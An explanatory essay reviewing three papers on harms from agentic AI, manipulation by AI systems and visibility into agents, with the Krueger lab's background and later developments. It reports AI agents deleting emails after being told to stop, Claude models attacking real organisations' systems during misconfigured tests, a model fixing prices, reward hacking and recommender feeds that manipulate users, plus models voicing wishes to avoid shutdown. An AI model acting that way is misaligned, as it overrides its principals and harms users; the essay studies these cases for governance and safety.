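# Agentic AI, Manipulation and Harms: Three Papers from the Krueger AI Safety Lab and Its Collaborators

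## What are the three papers, and who wrote them?

The Krueger AI Safety Lab was a research group at the University of Cambridge that David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, ran from 2021 to 2024. In 2023 and 2024, Krueger and a changing set of collaborators published three papers about AI agents and their effects on people. They use "AI agent" to mean a system that pursues long-range goals by acting directly in the world, with little supervision and few instructions on how to achieve those goals. Agency in this sense comes in degrees. A program that takes a request for a holiday, picks the flights and pays for them has a good deal more of it than one that only labels photographs.

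*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) examines the harms people should expect as systems gain agency. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines what it would mean for a system to manipulate people when no designer intended it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to find out where agents are used, for what purpose, and on whose behalf.

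### Krueger and the lab

Krueger trained in Montreal from 2013 to 2021, partly under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and then took a faculty post in Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning Lab. The group was new in May 2021, when a charity, the Long-Term Future Fund, offered it up to $200,000 for PhD students and computing (*May 2021*, 2021). The lab's full name appears in sources such as the ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*, but Krueger's own page at the University of Cambridge uses only "my research group".

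That page gives the group's purpose as reducing the risk of human extinction from AI systems that escape human control. Most of the topics it lists are technical, such as reward gaming, where a system scores well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted, but one is preventing the development and deployment of socially harmful AI systems. The three papers belong under that topic, which makes them a little unusual for the group. CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that funds Krueger's chair, highlights five publications in its profile *David Krueger*. Four are technical studies of how systems learn and go wrong, and the fifth is the paper on agentic harms.

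In 2023 Krueger was also a research director at the Frontier AI Taskforce, the British government body that became the AI Security Institute, and he initiated the public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He moved back to Montreal in 2024, and IVADO, a Montreal AI research consortium, lists him as an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal since that year. He is a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and his Mila profile still lists algorithmic manipulation among his research interests.

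Krueger is on leave from the university for 2026 and is not taking new students, according to the biography printed with his Fortune commentary, *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026). In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns to end the race to build superintelligence. Its core message is that AI "is not inevitable, it is a political choice". In September 2026, Vennavally-Rao quoted him in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (2026) calling for "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development".

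The papers are much milder than Krueger's campaign. Carroll and his co-authors say at most that precautions against manipulation are "likely warranted", and the paper on visibility does not recommend that anyone adopt its measures straight away.

### Who did what

The harms paper has 22 authors, 14 of them at Cambridge, who presented it in Chicago in June 2023 at FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. According to a note on the first page, Alan Chan of Mila, Krueger, and Tegan Maharaj of the University of Toronto directed and framed the project. Eleven people, not including Krueger, made the major contributions to the writing, and seven of them were at Cambridge. Most of the names are in random order, so Rebecca Salganik's place as second author doesn't indicate how much she contributed. Of the three papers, this one can best be described as the lab's own work,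 though its lead author was based in Montreal.

Only four people wrote the manipulation paper: Micah Carroll of the University of California, Berkeley; Chan; and Henry Ashton and Krueger, both at Cambridge. They presented it in Boston in the autumn of 2023 at EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms. Carroll and Chan led the work jointly, and Carroll's name comes first because of a coin flip. The paper draws on its authors' earlier work. Carroll had studied how recommendation software shifts people's preferences, Ashton had adapted definitions of intent from criminal law to AI systems, and Krueger had studied predictive software that can do better by changing its users than by predicting them well.

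The lab had a small part in *Visibility into AI Agents*. Twelve people wrote the paper for the 2024 FAccT conference in Rio de Janeiro, and three of them, including Krueger, were from Cambridge. Chan, the lead author, had by then joined the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, but was still affiliated with Mila. Two of the centre's researchers, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung, jointly supervised the project, and the centre presents the paper on its website as its own research.

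Only Chan and Krueger appear on all three papers, and Chan led or jointly led every one. Calling them "Alan Chan's papers, with Krueger" would be at least as accurate as calling them "the Krueger lab's papers". The harms paper defines agency by four characteristics: how little instruction a system needs, how directly it acts, how far it behaves as if it had a goal, and how far ahead it plans. The visibility paper uses a shortened version of this definition.

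### Two audiences

All three papers are *sociotechnical*, meaning that they study a technology together with the people and institutions that build it, run it and live with it. A sociotechnical researcher studying a program that ranks job applicants would ask how well the ranking predicts performance, but also who chose the past hires in the training data, whether a rejected applicant can appeal, and who is responsible for a bad decision. Carroll and colleagues recommend "sociotechnical measures" against manipulation, by which they mean auditing and more democratic control of AI systems, in addition to technical work on measuring manipulation.

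Research of this kind belongs to a field called FATE, short for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. FATE researchers study the harm algorithms already do in areas like health care, finance and policing, often to disadvantaged people. AI safety researchers tend to worry instead that future systems will become powerful enough to act against human wishes and hard to stop. Krueger comes from AI safety, and FAccT is a FATE conference. So the harms paper had to persuade an audience concerned with present injustice to care about systems that hardly anyone had yet deployed in 2023.

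Chan and colleagues start from a principle FATE researchers had been urging on one another, that they should anticipate harms and not just respond to them. If companies and armies have strong reasons to build more agentic systems, and researchers are openly trying to build them, then the harms those systems would do must be anticipated too. Chan and colleagues also connect agency to automated decision-making, a subject FATE researchers knew well, in which an algorithm settles a matter such as a benefit claim without a human. The harms of such decisions can be diffuse and slow to appear, and Chan and colleagues expect the same of agents. They see two differences. People give an agentic system a task without spelling out the method, and the system may go on making open-ended decisions for a long time.

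One obstacle to this argument was the suspicion of hype. Critics in FATE had warned for years against overstating what AI can do. The harms paper cites them with approval, but adds that understating what systems can do, or may soon do, is also a mistake, because people don't prepare for harms they have ruled out. That seems right, but it doesn't show how likely any particular harm is, and the argument for anticipating harms would be weak if agentic systems had never arrived.

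The other obstacle was responsibility. Some scholars regard talk of AI "agency" as a myth that hides the humans behind the machine. They think it encourages what Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio called sociotechnical blindness, the belief that AI systems came to be the way they are without human intervention. Chan and his co-authors share this worry and hold that people remain responsible, but they reject the further assumption that designers fully control what their systems do. They chose the word "agency" to contradict that assumption.

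A few months after the conference, Krueger described the harms paper in an interview on the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023). He said that incomplete human control could end in catastrophe if a system took up a goal "at odds with human existence". The paper's abstract mentions long-range effects on "marginalized or unconsidered stakeholders" but not extinction. The two claims are compatible, and it is fair to choose an emphasis to suit an audience, but the claim about extinction needs more evidence. The case for anticipating harm requires only that designers don't fully control their systems, which someone can accept even if they think human extinction is far-fetched.

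### Arguments without experiments

None of the three papers includes an experiment. The authors define terms, classify cases, review other people's results and make proposals. The harms paper could hardly have included an experiment, since most of the systems it discusses did not exist yet. Manipulation was hard to measure because outside researchers need a company's permission to study what its recommendation system does to users, and Carroll and colleagues observe that companies rarely give permission for research that could embarrass them. Even with access, researchers had no broadly accepted method for demonstrating manipulation, including in language models they could inspect from the inside.

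The papers should therefore be judged partly by what has happened since, some of which seems to support them. In the March 2026 commentary, Krueger described three incidents from a three-week period and called them a pattern. An AI agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another bulk-deleted the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, and kept going after she repeatedly told it to stop. A third, in China, reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

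The three incidents might be part of a pattern. They are enough to show that agents do such things outside the laboratory, but not how often, because nobody knows how many agents followed their instructions during those weeks, and Krueger picked these cases because they went wrong. He also points out that AI developers have no obligation to report such incidents or let outsiders investigate. That complaint is fair, but it weakens his own inference, since it means the public record is too incomplete to show whether there is a pattern. The visibility paper addresses a similar problem, with proposals for identifying agents, monitoring them as they run and logging what they did.

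### The machine learning behind the papers

In *machine learning*, a person writes a procedure that finds the rules a computer will follow, rather than writing the rules directly as in ordinary programming. The procedure runs a model (essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers) on examples, scores the results, and changes the numbers slightly to improve the score. For a spam filter, the examples would be emails that people have already sorted, and the score would be the number of mistakes. Researchers call the score a *loss* if training lowers it and a *reward* if training raises it.

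Developers choose the training examples and how the model is scored, but they don't choose the rules it learns, and with large models they often can't read those rules either. This is the technical basis for the claim that designers lack full control. It differs from a bug, which is a mistake in something a person wrote, because a model can surprise its developers even when it does exactly what its training rewarded.

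*Reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that deals most directly with agents. Chan and colleagues take their account of it from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. The learner, or agent, selects an action. Everything outside the agent, the environment, responds with a new situation and a reward, which is simply a number. Then the agent selects another action, and so on. Over *n* steps the total is

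R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

and training adjusts the agent so that its choices make this total as large as possible. The number of steps that count towards the total is the *time horizon*.

The horizon matters more than it might seem. In an invented example, a *recommender system*, software that decides which posts, videos or products a person sees next, is rewarded for the number of minutes a user watches each day and has two videos to choose from. The first holds the user for five minutes today and doesn't change their habits, so each later day also brings five minutes. The second holds them for only three minutes today, but it opens a series that gets them hooked, and each later day brings seven.

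With a horizon of one day, the first video gets more viewing, five minutes against three. With a horizon of three days, it gets 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 minutes and the second gets 3 + 7 + 7 = 17, so the choice that changes the user now has the higher total. The designers never asked the system to get people hooked, only to maximise minutes over a longer period. A system may fail to find the higher-reward strategy because it has too little data or training, so a reward for changing people doesn't guarantee that the system will do it. But as Carroll and colleagues remark, no recommender can addict a user in a single step, whereas one that optimises over many steps could.

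*Language models* start with a different kind of training, in which they learn to predict text, usually from an enormous body of internet writing. They pick up whatever patterns help them predict it, including manipulation, because people on the internet flatter, pressure and mislead each other. Developers then typically train the model further on human judgements of its answers. This stage uses reward again, giving the model a higher score for replies that people approve of, and a reply can win approval without being true or good for the reader.

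A *foundation model* is a large model that can serve as the base for many different products, as most well-known language models can. The company that trains the model, its *developer*, may be different from the company that offers it to users, the *deployer*. For example, Microsoft has built OpenAI's models into its own software, so OpenAI is the developer and Microsoft is the deployer. This division makes it harder to say who should monitor a system, because the deployer can usually see all its inputs and outputs, while an airline whose website the system visits sees only the booking.

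In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues did not count the foundation models of the time as agents. A model could be made more like an agent with *scaffolding*, which is extra software that gives it a memory, access to tools such as a web browser, and a routine for working through a task. AutoGPT, an early example, used GPT-4, the same model that answered questions in a chat window. It took a high-level goal from the user and had the model repeatedly write out its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of that plan and then an action.

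## What makes a system more agentic, and what harms could follow?

In the harms paper, Chan and colleagues count a system as more agentic the more it has of their four characteristics, especially in combination:

- *Underspecification*: how far a system can reach a given goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- *Directness of impact*: how far its actions affect the world without a human stepping in between.
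- *Goal-directedness*: how far it acts as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: how far it makes linked decisions, or predictions, over a long period.

Their example is a literature review, a survey of what researchers have published on a subject. A person using a search engine types the queries, picks out and reads the relevant papers, follows up their bibliographies and writes the review. A more agentic system needs only the topic. WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that searched the web to answer questions, could do some of these steps.

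The four characteristics increase by different amounts here. Underspecification increases most, since the user no longer says which papers matter. Planning increases too, because what the system reads next depends on what it has already found. Goal-directedness is harder to judge. A search engine also optimises something, the relevance of its results, but the newer system acts as if it had one objective for the whole job. Directness hardly changes, because although the system follows links without asking, it produces a document that has little effect until someone reads it.

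Directness can also increase with a 2026 agent. In *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots are assistants that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases if the user connects the right accounts. Given the same topic, a Dot could in principle email an author to ask for an unpublished draft or buy a paywalled article before the user had read anything.

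### Factory robots and mixed profiles

Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from *autonomy*, the ability to work for a long time without a human operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous but, in their view, have no agency, because the robots stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making.

The conclusion about welding robots seems right, but the reason given, how far their effects spread, isn't one of the paper's four characteristics. A better reason would be that someone has programmed every movement of a typical welding robot, which puts it near zero on underspecification and planning. Saying that the robots simply lack agency also treats agency as a yes-or-no property, which the paper is meant to avoid.

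A bigger difficulty is that the characteristics have no weights. A system that scores at least as high as another on all four is at least as agentic, but if each system scores higher on some characteristic, the scores don't settle which is more agentic. Suppose, with invented scores, that a Go-playing program gets 4 out of 5 for everything except directness, where it gets 1, and an email assistant gets 3 for underspecification, 4 for directness and 2 for each of the others. Adding the scores puts the Go program ahead, 13 to 11, but counting directness twice puts the assistant ahead, 15 to 14. Chan and colleagues give no reason to prefer either method.

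Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer an alternative with levels from 0 to 5. Their dimensions are autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its environment, and how much that environment matters to people), goal complexity and generality, which Chan and colleagues leave out. They score four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
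|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The four dimensions don't produce a single ranking, since the Waymo car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead use each dimension to judge something different: autonomy for how much live supervision a system needs, efficacy for how strict its safety requirements should be, goal complexity for how hard it will be to check its work, and generality for whether rules for a single sector are enough. A regulator would probably find this more useful than a ranking. The levels still rest on judgement, and some look arbitrary. For instance, complete control of a simulated world gets the same efficacy score as constrained control of the physical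 one.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems only by how much of a program's running the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the software does next. At higher levels, the model chooses tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code. They argue that nobody should build systems that can write and run code beyond constraints set in advance, because they found many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. The scale leaves out the stakes, so a program that writes and runs harmless code for a puzzle ranks above one that chooses from a fixed menu of bank transfers.

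### Why they expected agency to grow

Chan and colleagues gave five reasons to expect more agentic systems. The most obvious was profit: an agentic system needs less human labour, and since nobody tells it how to do the job, it may find a method that people would have missed. Armies might also fear falling behind rivals with weapons that act without human decisions. Researchers, companies and nations wanted the prestige of building such systems, and Chan and colleagues quoted the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Regulators were classifying AI by its uses and not restricting the development of agents. Finally, agency might emerge without anyone designing it. For example, adding "let's think step by step" to a request greatly improved language models' ability to reason over several steps, which long tasks require.

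On this basis, they predicted that scaling up existing methods would probably produce systems "appreciably more agentic" than the current ones. They did not claim that systems with much more agency than those already in development would come soon. One of their reference points was ACT-1, a system in development that could purportedly find and buy an item online on a single command.

They were right, but too cautious. In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies were still holding back from releasing agents that make purchases autonomously, because such an agent could drain a bank account. By December 2026, OpenAI was selling its agent, Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers. Meta's agent, Muse, can book travel, sell a car and get a bill lowered, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. Meta's chief executive, Mark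 Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

The profit motive has driven development so far, even without profits. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year, and Forlini reports that it needed cheaper models before it could offer Dots beyond its $100 tier. Users have also kept some control. Muse needs approval for more sensitive actions, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). In the harms paper's terms, Meta has allowed more underspecification while limiting directness, a choice that a single score for agency would hide.

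### Harms that build up slowly

Chan and colleagues worry about harms that are both *systemic* (pervading a society) and *delayed* (appearing long after their cause), because each decision behind them can look trivial. They cite software that may have helped raise rents across the US. ProPublica reported in 2022 that the software's maker, RealPage, was helping landlords set rents in a way that legal experts said could lead to cartel-like behaviour.

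The Justice Department later alleged that the software used competing landlords' confidential information to set rents and had features that limited price cuts. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data to set prices, may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. A judge has since approved the settlement, which includes no admission of wrongdoing. WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's case was continuing. In a separate class action by renters, a court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. None of these settlements establishes how much the software raised rents.

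The RealPage case is weak evidence that agency explains the harm. According to the government, landlords supplied the data and RealPage built the features that held rents up. The software could do this without planning ahead or finding its own method, as long as many landlords used it. Chan and colleagues partly concede the point in discussing social media. They say that many of the suspected harms there involve no algorithm trained to act over a long period, though they worry more about recommender systems that do plan ahead.

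Agency would matter if a system could start fixing prices without anyone designing it to. Something like this has happened in testing. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices in a business evaluation, after earlier calling the practice unethical.

### Who loses power

Chan and colleagues describe two ways in which people could lose the ability to govern themselves collectively. In one, humans lose power altogether. Separate groups each hand more decisions to capable systems because it benefits them, and no group finds the risk large enough to stop. The systems' long-term plans may then be very hard to understand, even if someone can explain a single decision. Chan and colleagues draw on the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that people's consent means little unless they can know why those in power decide as they do.

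In the other, power becomes concentrated among what Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the *coding elite*: software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors. Building more agentic systems takes so much computing power and data that mostly large companies can afford it, and those systems could take over work that software had never done, such as running a business. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Running consumer agents is expensive enough to favour big companies, but Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can copy.

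*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which Krueger wrote with five co-authors, made the fuller argument about lost power two years later. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but at least as much because these systems can't run without human work. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge will lose to companies that don't, and states will face similar pressure from other states. As wages shrink, people will lose buying power, and governments will have less reason to listen to them.

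Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would only shift the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They point to countries that live on oil revenue and have less need to answer to their citizens. Agency matters in this argument mainly because it makes AI a better substitute for people. The argument doesn't require any AI system to disobey anyone, so making each system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough to prevent the outcome.

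The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not decisive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so institutions can survive when a state depends somewhat less on taxpayers, though Norway still needs its workers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which has been a safe assumption so far. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. That is a good reason to work on one, but it doesn't show that the process has begun.

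### Systems that pursue the wrong thing

The remaining harms come from behaviour that designers fail to foresee. One kind is *reward hacking*, also called reward gaming. A system trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, left the course and turned in circles indefinitely, collecting points without finishing the race.

The boat's high goal-directedness and underspecification made the bad strategy possible, but its lack of directness kept the strategy harmless, because the boat can't affect anything outside the game. A system with the same fault could hurt people if it were in charge of loans or medical treatment. Chan and colleagues add that reward hacking can increase abruptly with larger models and longer training, because more capable systems are better at finding loopholes.

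An *instrumental goal* is one that helps a system reach some other goal. Money and power over people are useful for almost any purpose, so systems with very different purposes might all seek them without being told to. In 2023 the evidence for this was limited. Ethan Perez and colleagues had found that more reinforcement learning could make a language model more likely to express such goals, including persuading its operator not to shut it off. Chan and colleagues warned that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

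Evidence about actions now comes from four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. In each, its Claude models had entered real organisations' computer systems without authorisation during security tests built by an outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. They are a clear case of underspecification, because no human directed the individual steps and no instruction specified which systems the exercise covered.

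Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further study, it found that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had continued even when this could cause harm. One model recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped once it realised that its environment was real, but in most reruns it kept going.

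That is good evidence that developers don't fully control agentic systems, but much weaker evidence of power-seeking. Getting into a system was an instrumental goal in a small way, because it was a step towards finishing the exercise, but Anthropic found no concealment, coordination or aim beyond the task. A search of about 481 million transcripts, largely from tests and training, found no other case as serious. Anthropic is judging its own products, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

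People also contributed a good deal to the incidents by misconfiguring the tests, running the models without the usual safeguards and asking for an attack. Newer models are not necessarily more prone to this fault. In a simulated version of the worst incident, the model involved was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

### The objections

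Some critics fear that the word "agency" lets humans escape responsibility for what AI systems do. Chan and colleagues respond with an analogy from employment law. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee harms someone, and this doesn't require denying that the employee acted. They also want attention paid to the commercial pressure on developers. Their reply is logically sound, and the Anthropic assessment shows that a company can admit both a model's recklessness and its own mistakes. It is less clear whether courts and the public will keep a system's agency separate from the question of human responsibility.

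Others objected that progress was slower than the paper implied, or that AI products fail too often to be deployed widely. The authors accepted that the technical problems were real and that past optimism had often been wrong, but they expected scaling to continue and hype to outweigh caution. Events have since proved them right about speed. As for caution, Summer Yue's own employer used OpenClaw as the model for Muse even after an OpenClaw agent had deleted her emails.

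The last objection is that forecasts like this treat technology as inevitable, which relieves developers of responsibility and discourages regulation. Chan and colleagues sensibly answer that someone can campaign to ban a kind of system and still study how to limit its damage in case the campaign fails. Krueger has since taken up such campaigning. But their survey of incentives barely covers what might make a company hold back, as companies sometimes do. OpenAI, for example, delayed a new model over safety concerns less than a day before it launched Dots on an existing one, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

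### What became of the proposals

Developers now run *pre-deployment studies*, which are experiments and simulations done before release. Chan and colleagues warned that failing to observe harm in such a study doesn't make a system safe, and the Claude incidents support this warning. Anthropic says it saw no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its pre-release checks, partly because it had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added such an exercise.

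Researchers have made some progress on *metrics of agency*. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring goal complexity by the length of the tasks a system can reliably complete, compared with the effort they take a human. OpenAI's LifeVal evaluation measures how well agents perform chores such as ordering groceries and booking classes, whereas the harms paper called for metrics that would help researchers find out when agency causes damage.

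The binding proposals have fared worse. *Compute limits* would cap the computing power developers may use, to slow the growth of agency and allow time for safeguards. The EU's AI Act uses training compute to determine which general-purpose models carry extra duties, but does not cap it. Anthropic now supports a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing AI development, which has a similar purpose, but that support imposes no limit.

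Chan and colleagues also suggested barring systems above a *threshold of agency* from critical sectors such as energy, finance, health care or the military. No government seems to have adopted such a threshold, and their scheme couldn't set one because it has no way to combine the four characteristics into a single measure. Separate limits on each characteristic would be easier to write. For example, a hospital regulator could require a human to approve every prescription, which would limit directness without restricting the other three.

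The authors take the idea of an "FDA for algorithms" from the legal scholar Andrew Tutt. This agency would examine each system before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. OpenAI instead tested Dots on its highest-paying subscribers and decided for itself when the product was ready for more people.

*Democratic control of data* would give the public a say in what developers may train on. The RealPage settlement comes closest to this, since it restricts the data a company may use and appoints someone to check that the company complies. But prosecutors negotiated it after the alleged harm, and it gives tenants no say over the data.

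## When does an AI system manipulate people without anyone intending it?

Suppose a news site trains software to predict which article each reader will click, and scores it on accuracy without specifying how to achieve it. The software can raise its score by learning more about the readers or by making them easier to predict. For example, it could show them one kind of story until they click on little else, or drive away readers whose tastes are hard to guess. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) called changing the readers a form of cheating.

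In their terms, an incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it wouldn't. So a system might never learn to change its users even if doing so would improve its score, perhaps because its training rewards only the next click.

Changing how programs are trained can reveal an incentive that was hidden from them. Krueger and his co-authors had simple programs play a game in which cooperating lowered a program's score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. A program that learns only from the current round should never cooperate, and with ordinary training the programs almost never did. They then added an outer layer of training, which ran many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of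 the best. Many programs now cooperated, even though the scoring of each round had not changed.

In a simulated news recommender, the same outer layer helped the system predict accurately sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. Because the researchers built the simulation so that articles change readers' interests, the result is not evidence of how easily real readers change. It does show that a routine engineering choice can reveal an incentive nobody meant to give the system.

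### Where the incentive comes from

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a system's actions, the things they affect and the resulting rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. For a social media feed, the path to worry about is:

post shown today → user's habits tomorrow → reward tomorrow

The feed can gain by changing the user only if such a path exists. Whether it does gain depends on how much each kind of post earns and, as with the two videos in the earlier example, on the time horizon. In an invented feed, neutral posts earn 0.5 at every step, while habit-forming posts earn 0.2 at the first step and 0.9 at each of the next two. A system that optimizes over one step picks the neutral posts, but a system that optimizes over three steps picks the habit-forming ones, because they earn 2.0 in total against 1.5.

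Krueger and his co-authors tried to remove the incentive by moving each learning program to a different copy of the environment after every step. In the invented feed, a program that showed a habit-forming post would get 0.2, and the later 0.9 would go to whichever program came next. This largely worked in the simple games but not in the news simulation.

### Four axes and a missing definition

In the manipulation paper, Carroll and colleagues found that ideas of manipulation vary along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The abstract of their March 2023 preprint also gave a definition that didn't include harm, under which a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The conference version describes the axes and the problems with each but doesn't settle on a definition.

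That was probably wise, though it gives less guidance to anyone who has to decide a case. It also means that some criticism targets a position the final paper doesn't take. For example, Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues against the preprint's definition.

An *incentive* is the easiest of the four to define. A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way if doing so would raise its reward, or lower its loss, in training. Researchers can look for one by drawing the diagram or by running simple tests like Krueger's. In the feed, three-step scoring creates an incentive to form habits, but one-step scoring doesn't. If an incentive were enough for manipulation, even a system that never discovered the habit-forming strategy would count as manipulative. Yet requiring an incentive to change people might exclude a language model that pressures readers only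 because it learned to imitate pushy people.

A system has *intent* in the sense used here if its behaviour looks like the product of reasoning or planning about how an action serves an objective. It need not be conscious. One way to check for intent is to remove the suspected effect and see whether the system still makes the same choice. Suppose the habit-forming posts stopped forming habits, and so earned 0.2 in the first step and the ordinary 0.5 in each of the next two. Their total would fall to 1.2, below the 1.5 for neutral posts, and the three-step system would switch to neutral posts. So it was choosing the habit-forming posts because of their effect on the user, which is about as much intent as such a program can have.

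For a large model, nobody can list the options and payoffs like this. Tarsney objects that the words "as if" don't help much, because a system may push people in a consistent direction even though its behaviour fits no coherent set of goals. If manipulation required intent, such a system wouldn't count as manipulative. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that intent separates a systematic pattern of manipulation from an accident. Without that requirement, a feed that happened to show someone an upsetting post at random could count as a manipulator.

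*Covertness* is how unaware a person is of the way a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Many scholars treat it as essential to manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weak points in a person's decision-making, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still uses a similar definition. But it isn't obvious what has to be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether it is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the origin of the message. If it is the origin, all unlabelled AI text would count as manipulative, which seems far too broad.

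Researchers can measure covertness by asking people what they know about the system, or vary it by changing what people are told. The experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) showed one group a label saying that they would talk to an AI, and another group a notice that the chatbot was intended to persuade them. Of the people who saw neither, 98% already knew that they were talking to a chatbot, so few people could learn anything from the label. The notice of intent did reduce persuasion, though only 79% of the people who saw it recalled it correctly afterwards.

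So hiding a purpose can make influence stronger. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), which tested defences against manipulative chatbot designs in live conversations, suggests that the ability to recognise manipulation may be separate from the ability to resist it. In the invented feed, most users would know that the company wants their attention. The covert part is that the feed was giving up clicks today to form a habit, which few users would realise.

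*Harm* means leaving someone worse off, but it's hard to decide by what standard. The feed's numbers would be the same whether the habit was ten minutes of Spanish practice or scrolling until three in the morning, so they can't settle the question. A definition of manipulation that required harm would leave out tricking people for their own good, such as exaggerating the short-term benefits of exercise, an example Tarsney gives. But luring a friend to a surprise party would count as manipulation if harm didn't matter at all.

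Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish two kinds of harm. A *process harm* is getting around someone's reasoning, which they regard as part of all manipulation. An *outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt works and the result is bad for the person. The distinction is useful for measurement, but it makes tricking someone into attending their own surprise party harmful by definition, without an argument that it harms them.

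### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Rational persuasion gives people reasons openly. Coercion restricts their options, usually with a threat they can see, and deception gives them a false belief. The company behind the feed could persuade users by explaining why a daily visit is worthwhile, coerce them by locking their photos until they visit, or deceive them with a fake message from a friend. The habit-forming feed does none of these things, and it could work even if every post were true and every user were free to leave.

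Definitions of manipulation and deception vary. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. For Tarsney, deception misleads people's beliefs, while manipulation misleads their choices.

Tarsney counts a statement as manipulative if it tends to move a person's choice further from the one they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where they have seen all the relevant public information and had enough time to think. The system's intent doesn't matter. Tarsney doesn't require secrecy either, because people can know that an advertisement is manipulating them and still be harmed by it.

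The account has a big practical advantage, since researchers could in principle put people in roughly those conditions and ask them. Tarsney admits that evaluating even one model would take thousands of hours of human work, and proposes that other AI systems do much of the checking. The account also counts honest mistakes as manipulation. If a chatbot gives the wrong departure time and the traveller misses a train, it has led them away from the choice they would endorse, but hardly anyone would call that manipulation. Habits are also difficult to handle, because a user might reject the feed before the habit forms and defend it afterwards, and more information and time to think wouldn't necessarily show which answer should count.

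Klenk also rejects covertness as a requirement for manipulation, arguing in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes overt but always careless. He later replaced "careless" with "indifferent", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the old word suggested lazy people rather than clever schemers. On this view, manipulators choose whatever influences people effectively rather than whatever reveals good reasons to them. One of his examples is a digital health assistant that tells a user to be ashamed of ordering a meal. The shaming is overt, but it is a poor way of giving someone a reason.

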